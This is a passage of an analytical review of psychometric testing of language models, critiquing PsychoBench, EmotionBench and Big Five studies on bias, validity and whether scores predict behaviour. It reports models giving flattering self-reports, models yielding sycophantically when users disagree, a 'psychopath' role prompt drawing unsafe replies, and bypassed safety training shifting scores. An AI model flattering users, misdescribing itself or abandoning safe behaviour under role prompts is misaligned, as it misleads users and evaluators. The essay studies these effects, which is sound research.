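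It is less clear which scores to believe. GPT-4's answers to single items may be more candid, or the model may be non-committal when it has little context. Huang's reliability study could not have detected the effect, because all of its 2,500 settings showed the model at least 17 items at a time. In Salecha's experiment, GPT-3.5's scores changed by an average of 0.34 points when the number of items shown at once rose from one to ten. The largest difference Huang's team found for any of the five features it varied was smaller, at 0.29 points, although the two teams used different questionnaires.

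### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a combination of trait, bias and noise:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent *i*'s raw answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the noise roughly cancels and

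$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives the estimates

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose that a model averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point extraversion scale, whose midpoint is 3, and 3.9 on the reverse-keyed items. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.5 − 3.9)/2 = 3.3, and its bias estimate is (4.5 + 3.9)/2 − 3 = 1.2. The model is barely on the extraverted side but strongly inclined to agree. A researcher could therefore report it as extraverted, with a score of 4.5, by using only the forward-keyed items, or as introverted, with a score of 6 − 3.9 = 2.1, by using only the reverse-keyed ones. On a five-point scale, Sühr's agree bias is twice this bias estimate, so GPT-3.5's 1.5 corresponds to a bias of about 0.75.

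In this model, flattering answers become part of the trait estimate instead of counting as bias, because they follow the content of the items.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, one item per conversation, and compared them with 20,993 people, treating each model as one respondent. The correlation between *F* and *R* should be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Depending on the trait, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

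Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of 0.68 gives a share of 84 per cent. Across the five traits, the share is 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

These percentages apply to the differences between models, so they don't mean that more than four-fifths of any one model's score is bias. If every model had the same trait level, even a slight bias would account for all the differences in their scores. The high share therefore reflects both strong biases and small differences in the models' traits.

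The same bias can make a test look reliable. Meyer's team added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments, and measured how closely the items in each one correlate. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked very consistent, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On those with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, consistency was about zero. Across the instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

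The correlations between *F* and *R* hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items that contain no negation, so mishandled negations do not explain the result. This also weakens Huang's objection to Sühr, because the pattern doesn't depend on how well models handle strict opposites.

Huang's team could fairly object to the choice of models. Forty-six of the 56 are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half of those have no more than about 7.5 billion. Five models gave the same number to every item, although leaving them out did not change the direction of any correlation. The other ten are proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Their average bias across the instruments was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models were no more biased than the median individual on agreeableness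 and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Leading models therefore still show some bias, but it is a weaker explanation for their scores than the headline figure suggests.

Meyer and colleagues point out that ten proprietary models are too few for standard statistical tests. They also tested models only in their default state and at temperature zero, included no base models, and covered only personality and risk. Their equation leaves out other habits, such as preferring extreme or middle answers. They also don't know where the bias comes from. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, which would be odd if the cause were training that rewards agreement with users.

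### One profile for most models

In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning whether the items are relevant to the trait and to the respondents, in this case language models. The original items, written for people, fell short, but items adapted for models could pass. The team then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

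Even with better items, Zierahn's team did not find the five-trait structure of the Big Five across models. Only 3 per cent of the variance lay between models, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were effectively one. Sühr's team had earlier failed to find the structure across personas. Thin personas and items about parties therefore can't fully explain the result.

The team also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training systematically moved scores towards desirable traits. Part of this shift may come from models learning to answer questions at all, which base models do poorly. But the shift fits with Salecha's results and with PsychoBench, where bypassing GPT-4's safety training generally moved its scores back towards the human averages.

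Other studies have found much the same profile across models. *AI Psychometrics* described the BFI profiles of six early English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous". In an earlier position paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 on agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people, and all three scored about a point lower than people on neuroticism.

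Such a shared profile is compatible with Meyer's finding that bias dominates. Two models could both have an agreeableness of 4.2, one with a bias of +0.3 and the other with a bias of −0.3. The first would average 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 2.1 on the reverse-keyed ones, and the second would average 3.9 and 1.5. Both are clearly on the desirable side, yet they differ only in bias. A lean that all models share adds nothing to the differences between them, so it doesn't affect Meyer's percentages or Zierahn's 3 per cent. Both 2026 studies found that models differ little in the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

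However, the trait estimates in Meyer and colleagues' study cluster near the midpoint, which leaves little room for a strong shared lean. The most likely reason is that they showed models one item at a time, the condition in which Salecha's team also found GPT-4 close to the midpoint. The many small models in Meyer's sample may also have contributed.

The desirable profile could still be accurate. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and even-tempered, and if that training succeeds, a high agreeableness score is accurate.

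Models may also differ in ways that the Big Five miss. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five dimensions in models' descriptions of themselves, including verbosity and guardedness, none of which correlated reliably with the BFI. The models' scores were nearly the same from run to run. But direct questions and scenario questions ranked the models in unrelated orders even when they targeted the same dimension, so writing new items does not by itself remove the influence of question format.

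### The neuroticism and Lying scores in PsychoBench

PsychoBench includes two neuroticism scales, one in the BFI and one in the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which has yes-or-no items and also includes a Lying scale. Huang and colleagues note that the two neuroticism scales overlap but do not comment on how differently some models score on them.

| | Neuroticism, BFI (1–5) | Neuroticism, Eysenck (0–24) | Lying, Eysenck (0–21) |
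|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 2.7 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 1.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 21.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| People | 3.3 | 10.5 (men), 12.5 (women) | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) |

In PsychoBench, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 both score much lower than people on neuroticism in the BFI and much higher on the Eysenck scale. Across the five models in the table, the calculated correlation between the two neuroticism scales is about zero, compared with about 0.7 for the two extraversion scales. Five models are far too few to put much weight on either figure, but two tests of the same trait should not place the same model on opposite sides of the human average.

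A habit of answering yes is an obvious possible explanation for GPT-3.5's neuroticism score of 21.8 on the Eysenck questionnaire, but PsychoBench does not give the scoring key needed to check it. If yes counts towards neuroticism on nearly every item, a model that always answered yes would score close to 24, while reverse-keyed items in the BFI would cancel much of the habit's effect. If yes counts towards neuroticism on only half the items, such a model would score about 12, and GPT-3.5's score would need another explanation.

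Huang and colleagues' role-play experiment suggests that a fixed answering habit does not fully explain the scores. GPT-3.5's Eysenck score fell from 21.8 to 9.7 when it played a hero and to 7.3 when it played a psychopath, while its BFI score fell from 2.3 to 1.8 and 1.9, respectively. Both scales show the model as calmer in both roles, but they place it differently relative to people. One would expect this pattern if the items have different baselines for models and people, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

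A habit of agreeing with every item can't explain at least one result in PsychoBench, text-davinci-003's perfect score of 24 on the optimism scale. Three of the six scored items are optimistic and three are pessimistic, so a model that strongly agreed with all of them would score 12. To score 24, text-davinci-003 had to reject the pessimistic items as firmly as it endorsed the optimistic ones, though it may have chosen those answers because they were flattering.

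The Lying scale was built to detect flattering answers. One of its items is "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?", and a person who says yes is probably exaggerating. GPT-4 scored 18.0 out of 21, compared with about 7 for people. Huang and colleagues describe the scale's purpose correctly, but they present the high scores as evidence that models have more negative traits than people, and call the disposition "hypocritical". The scale's name is misleading, as their role-play results show. GPT-3.5 scored 17.6 when it played a hero and only 2.5 when it played a liar.

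A more natural reading is that the Lying score is a reason to doubt GPT-4's other scores, including its very low neuroticism on both scales. *The Personality Trap* (2026) likewise considers flattering answers a particular concern for questionnaires with such a scale. But this reading relies on an assumption from human psychology that everyone has some ordinary faults, so a person who denies them all is unlikely to be telling the truth. Nobody has established what an honest answer from a language model about its habits would be.

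## Whether the scores predict behaviour, and whether "personality" and "emotion" are the right terms

PsychoBench and EmotionBench each contain one test of whether the scores correspond to what a model does, and both tests used GPT-3.5.

### Roles and refusals

In PsychoBench, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play a helpful assistant (the default), an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath and a liar. In each role, the model filled in the scales and then took two other tests. TruthfulQA contains multiple-choice questions with one best answer each. SafetyQA contains questions that may draw out harmful replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was safe. The psychopath and the liar scored higher on the Dark Triad and gave more unsafe replies. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was similar across roles except for the liar, which did badly. The team concluded that the scales show "satisfied validity".

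The trouble is that an instruction to play a psychopath affects both the questionnaire and the safety test. Let *R* be the role, *S* the scale score and *B* the behaviour, all standardised to a variance of 1:

$$S = aR + u, \qquad B = bR + v$$

The terms *u* and *v* stand for everything else that influences the score and the behaviour, respectively. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, the correlation between *S* and *B* is *ab*, which can be high even if the role is the only link between the score and the behaviour. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the score predicts behaviour while the role stays the same, for example across models in their default state. PsychoBench has default scores for five models, but the team ran the behavioural tests on only one.

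The Lying scale results also fit the team's conclusion poorly, because the role that gave wrong answers, the liar, scored low on Lying. Huang and colleagues explain that the model treats the everyday faults in the items as bad behaviour, so it denies them when playing a hero and admits them when playing a liar.

Still, the experiment could have failed, because safety training might have produced a model that described itself as a psychopath but still answered every question safely. Instead, some of GPT-3.5's answers were unsafe.

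For EmotionBench, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to describe twenty demographic groups, combining five ethnicities with the labels female, male, gay and lesbian. They made these requests with no situation in the prompt, after each of ten unpleasant situations, and after pleasant or neutral versions of the same ten. GPT-3.5 never refused when the prompt contained no situation. It refused 29.5 per cent of requests after the unpleasant situations and 12.5 per cent after the others, or 59 and 25 out of 200 if the team made each request once. The team assumed that a refusal means the model has detected toxicity, and inferred that unpleasant situations make toxic output more likely.

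But a model that refuses has not written anything toxic, and it may refuse because the request looks suspicious. A prompt that tells it to imagine a quarrel and then describe Black women could look like an invitation to insult them. This would also explain why refusals rose after pleasant situations, which a bad mood cannot explain. One jealousy situation accounts for 4.5 of those 12.5 percentage points.

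The unpleasant versions produced more than twice as many refusals as the pleasant ones, so the content of the story matters. But the team picked the ten situations with the most extreme mood scores, so we can't tell whether refusals rise with the score. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023), whom Huang's team cites, provide more direct evidence. They found that GPT-3.5 was most likely to show bias after a sad story, less likely after a happy one and least likely after a neutral one.

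Huang's team is more cautious in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, which cites both benchmarks. They write that reliability "is not sufficient for validity", since a model might answer a scale consistently and still behave inconsistently, and they leave validity to future research. This remark concerns the BFI, also one of PsychoBench's scales, so the remark is hard to reconcile with the earlier verdict of satisfactory validity.

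### Serapio-García's validation study

The best support for Huang's position comes from a paper by researchers outside the team, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which EmotionBench relies on. In it, Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models. They simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. They put one item in each prompt and counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

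Serapio-García's team compared the BFI with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Convergent validity requires scores for the same trait to correlate across the two tests. Discriminant validity requires that correlation to be higher than the correlations between different traits, and the team set the minimum average difference at 0.40.

| Model | Same-trait correlation | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|
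| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The first three models in the table and two versions of Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters reached the margin. GPT-3.5, the model in both of Huang's behavioural tests, did not, and neither did the two Llama 2 chat models in PsychoBench. GPT-3.5's figures imply that its score for one trait correlated at about 0.56, on average, with its scores for the others, so the scales barely separated the five traits in the model that Huang's team used to validate them.

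Huang and colleagues cite a study by Serapio-García's team as showing that scales designed for people keep satisfactory validity on language models. The team claims only that personality measurements are valid for some models under specific prompts. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), keeps this qualification.

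To test criterion validity, the team gave the models 11 more questionnaires on things that correlate with personality in people. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness, for example, correlated at 0.74 with how much it valued achievement. In most of the instruction-tuned models, as in people, extraverted respondents reported more positive moods on one of these questionnaires, the PANAS, and neurotic respondents reported more negative moods. This gives EmotionBench some support, although it concerns how the scales relate to each other and not how a mood changes after an event.

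Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that agreement among questionnaires might come from their shared format. They therefore told four models to be, for instance, "extremely" talkative or "a bit" silent, and had them write social media posts. A separate program estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

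That figure is impressive, but the same instructions shaped both the posts and the questionnaire answers, as in PsychoBench's role-play. The instructed trait level correlated at about 0.77 with the estimates from the posts, averaged over the four models, and at 0.80 or more with questionnaire scores in 11 of the 12 models that took that test. Multiplying these correlations gives a rough estimate that the instructions alone would produce a correlation of about 0.6 or higher between questionnaire and posts, which leaves little for a lasting trait to explain. The result does show that a model can express an assigned character in its writing as well as on a questionnaire, which is useful to chatbot designers.

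In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. Other researchers have since run such tests, with less encouraging results.

### Conversations, everyday questions and behavioural tasks

For *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (2024), Zou, Wang and colleagues built 500 chatbots with different personality designs and had people talk to them. The chatbots' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with the personalities people perceived and with the quality of the interaction. This is striking because the personality design could influence both the scores and the conversations. However, people's impressions are imperfect evidence, because a chatbot helping with a task may have few chances to show anxiety, for example. The team found that the task affected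 the results.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five possible responses. Earlier, 681 people had taken a short Big Five test and rated how close the responses were to their own thinking. The researchers labelled a response agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. They then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each response, and ranked the five traits for each model by the average probability of the responses labelled with that trait.

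These rankings agreed poorly with those from the 44-item BFI, with an average rank correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.77 between two versions of the BFI. A ranking of five traits is very coarse, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, but the difference between the two averages was statistically significant. By contrast, people's questionnaire scores did predict which responses they identified with.

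The researchers also offer an explanation for the mismatch. Models could easily identify which trait a BFI item measures, but they were close to chance with the everyday responses. The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the trait, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers to the original BFI, but only 24 per cent in the rewritten version. The answers to the rewritten items also agreed more closely with the everyday responses. Much of the apparent consistency of a model's personality therefore seems to depend on recognising which trait each item measures.

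Song and colleagues measured models' probabilities for responses that someone else had written, rather than observing what the models wrote freely. Long responses tend to have lower probabilities, although correcting for length did not remove the gap. The labels also rely on self-report, since they come from what people said they identified with. A response that appeals to agreeable people might be a poor sign of agreeableness in a chatbot.

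Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, came closest to the behavioural experiments that psychologists use. (This is Pengrui Han, not the Han of the contamination study.) They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-control, followed by tasks on four kinds of behaviour:

- risk-taking, in a game where each extra card may bring a gain or a large loss;
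- social bias, from how a model pairs groups of names with good and bad words;
- honesty, from whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same when it reviews an answer;
- sycophancy, from whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest models did better, with the direction matching in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. The same Qwen model had the correlation of 0.90 in Song's study, but this fell to 0.05 with the ten-item BFI, so the two studies' results for Qwen do not establish a pattern.

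The figures for single models are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, Han and colleagues used variation across 27 runs with different prompts, temperatures and random samples. This in effect tests whether a model is more sycophantic in the runs where it calls itself more agreeable. A model with a perfectly stable trait would fail this test, because its score would hardly vary. Comparing many models in their default state would be fairer, but 12 models are few for that comparison.

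Their experiment with personas avoids this problem. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had at most a weak effect on whether they gave in to the user. Telling them to be self-controlled raised their self-control scores but did not reliably change their risk-taking. In PsychoBench, by contrast, the psychopath role made GPT-3.5 less safe, probably because the word "psychopath" already implies harmful replies, whereas "agreeable" gives little indication of whether to change one's mind on a moral dilemma. If so, a role affects behaviour when it more or less describes that behaviour, and a questionnaire score would add little to what one could predict from the instruction.

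*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar position on tests of sexism, racism and morality. It recommends behavioural tests that resemble the tasks models perform in practice, while still using psychological theory to guide what the tests cover.

### What "personality" could refer to

PsychoBench claims that models have distinct traits. If this is literally true, personality is a property of the model, as it is of a person, and scores should differ between models, stay similar when the prompt changes, and predict behaviour in tasks that do not mention the trait. There is little evidence for any of these three predictions.

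A score might instead describe a character that the model plays under a particular prompt. PsychoBench's procedure supports this somewhat, because its standard prompt begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The default personality that Huang and colleagues report for a model is therefore also a role. When they told GPT-3.5 to be an ordinary person, its scores came close to the human averages. So at least part of the difference between GPT-3.5 and people in PsychoBench comes from GPT-3.5 playing an assistant rather than an ordinary person.

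The reliability study supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 gave very different BFI answers when Huang's team told it directly to be a certain kind of person, but not when the team conveyed the personality through a multiple-choice answer or a biography the model had written. When it played heroes, its scores were similar to its default scores, which the team attributes to a positive bias in the model.

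Models fall into a similar, rather virtuous character when nobody asks for another, and the obvious explanation is training, not role-play. Training can leave a model with dispositions (tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs), which may show better in behaviour than in self-descriptions. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a questionnaire about values such as security and achievement. Training shifted everyday responses in a similar direction in all four pairs (an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical). But within each pair, that shift was not similar to the shift in questionnaire scores (−0.10), so the questionnaire had picked up something other than the change in how the models were inclined to respond.

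Researchers can also look for dispositions inside a model. Han and colleagues mention persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to tendencies such as sycophancy or making things up. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a tendency by adjusting the activity along its direction while the model runs. Unlike a questionnaire, this lets them change the supposed cause and observe the effect on behaviour. These tendencies are much narrower than the Big Five, though, and may not group together in a model as human traits do.

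A model's answers can reflect both a role and a disposition, since training can make one character the default. This explanation fits the evidence on Big Five scores better than a human-like trait does. "Personality" may still be a reasonable word for how a chatbot comes across to its users, but in that case researchers should measure users' impressions, and the self-reports in Zou's study were a poor substitute.

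### Feeling, predicting and writing in character

The word "emotion" raises a different problem, because a model's score for "afraid" could increase for at least three reasons. The model might be in some state that works like fear, it might be predicting what a person would feel, or it might be writing as a frightened character would. Researchers cannot use EmotionBench to distinguish these. Its prompt, "Imagine you are the protagonist in the situation", is a request to play a character, and a model could satisfy it equally well by predicting human feelings accurately.

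The human participants received the same instruction. Imagining a frightening walk home can make a person a little afraid, but some participants may have reported only what they would expect to feel, so the human baseline partly measures prediction too. This makes the comparison between models and people fairer than it first appears, but also weakens the scores as evidence of feeling in either group.

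A simple control would be to ask the model what a stranger would feel in the same situation. If the answers matched those it gives as the protagonist, there would be no reason to read the protagonist's answers as reports about the model itself. A second approach is to test whether the supposed emotion affects a task unrelated to the story. The refusal test was a sensible attempt at this in principle, but the instruction to imagine the situation could shape the later answers without any emotion.

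Huang and colleagues say they chose self-report because models can only take in and produce text. Researchers therefore can't measure heart rate or facial expressions, but they could still test how a model handles emotional material or analyse what it writes when it hasn't been asked about its mood.

Huang's later work found that a model told to pick a secret number does not settle on one. This makes it risky to assume that a hidden mood persists from one answer to the next, as a person's mood can without anyone restating its cause. Picking a number differs from having a mood, though, and the result does not exclude emotion-like states while a model processes a text. EmotionBench's scores do not require a lasting mood, because the story is still in the prompt when the model fills in the scale.

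A model can have the emotional alignment named in EmotionBench's later title without feeling anything. The paper also sets "emotional robustness", or staying steady when faced with negative emotions, as a goal, and the two goals can conflict. A customer-service chatbot that reacted to an insult as people do would be well aligned but not robust. GPT-4's large mood changes might be a fault by either standard, but a model whose scores never changed would be robust without being aligned.
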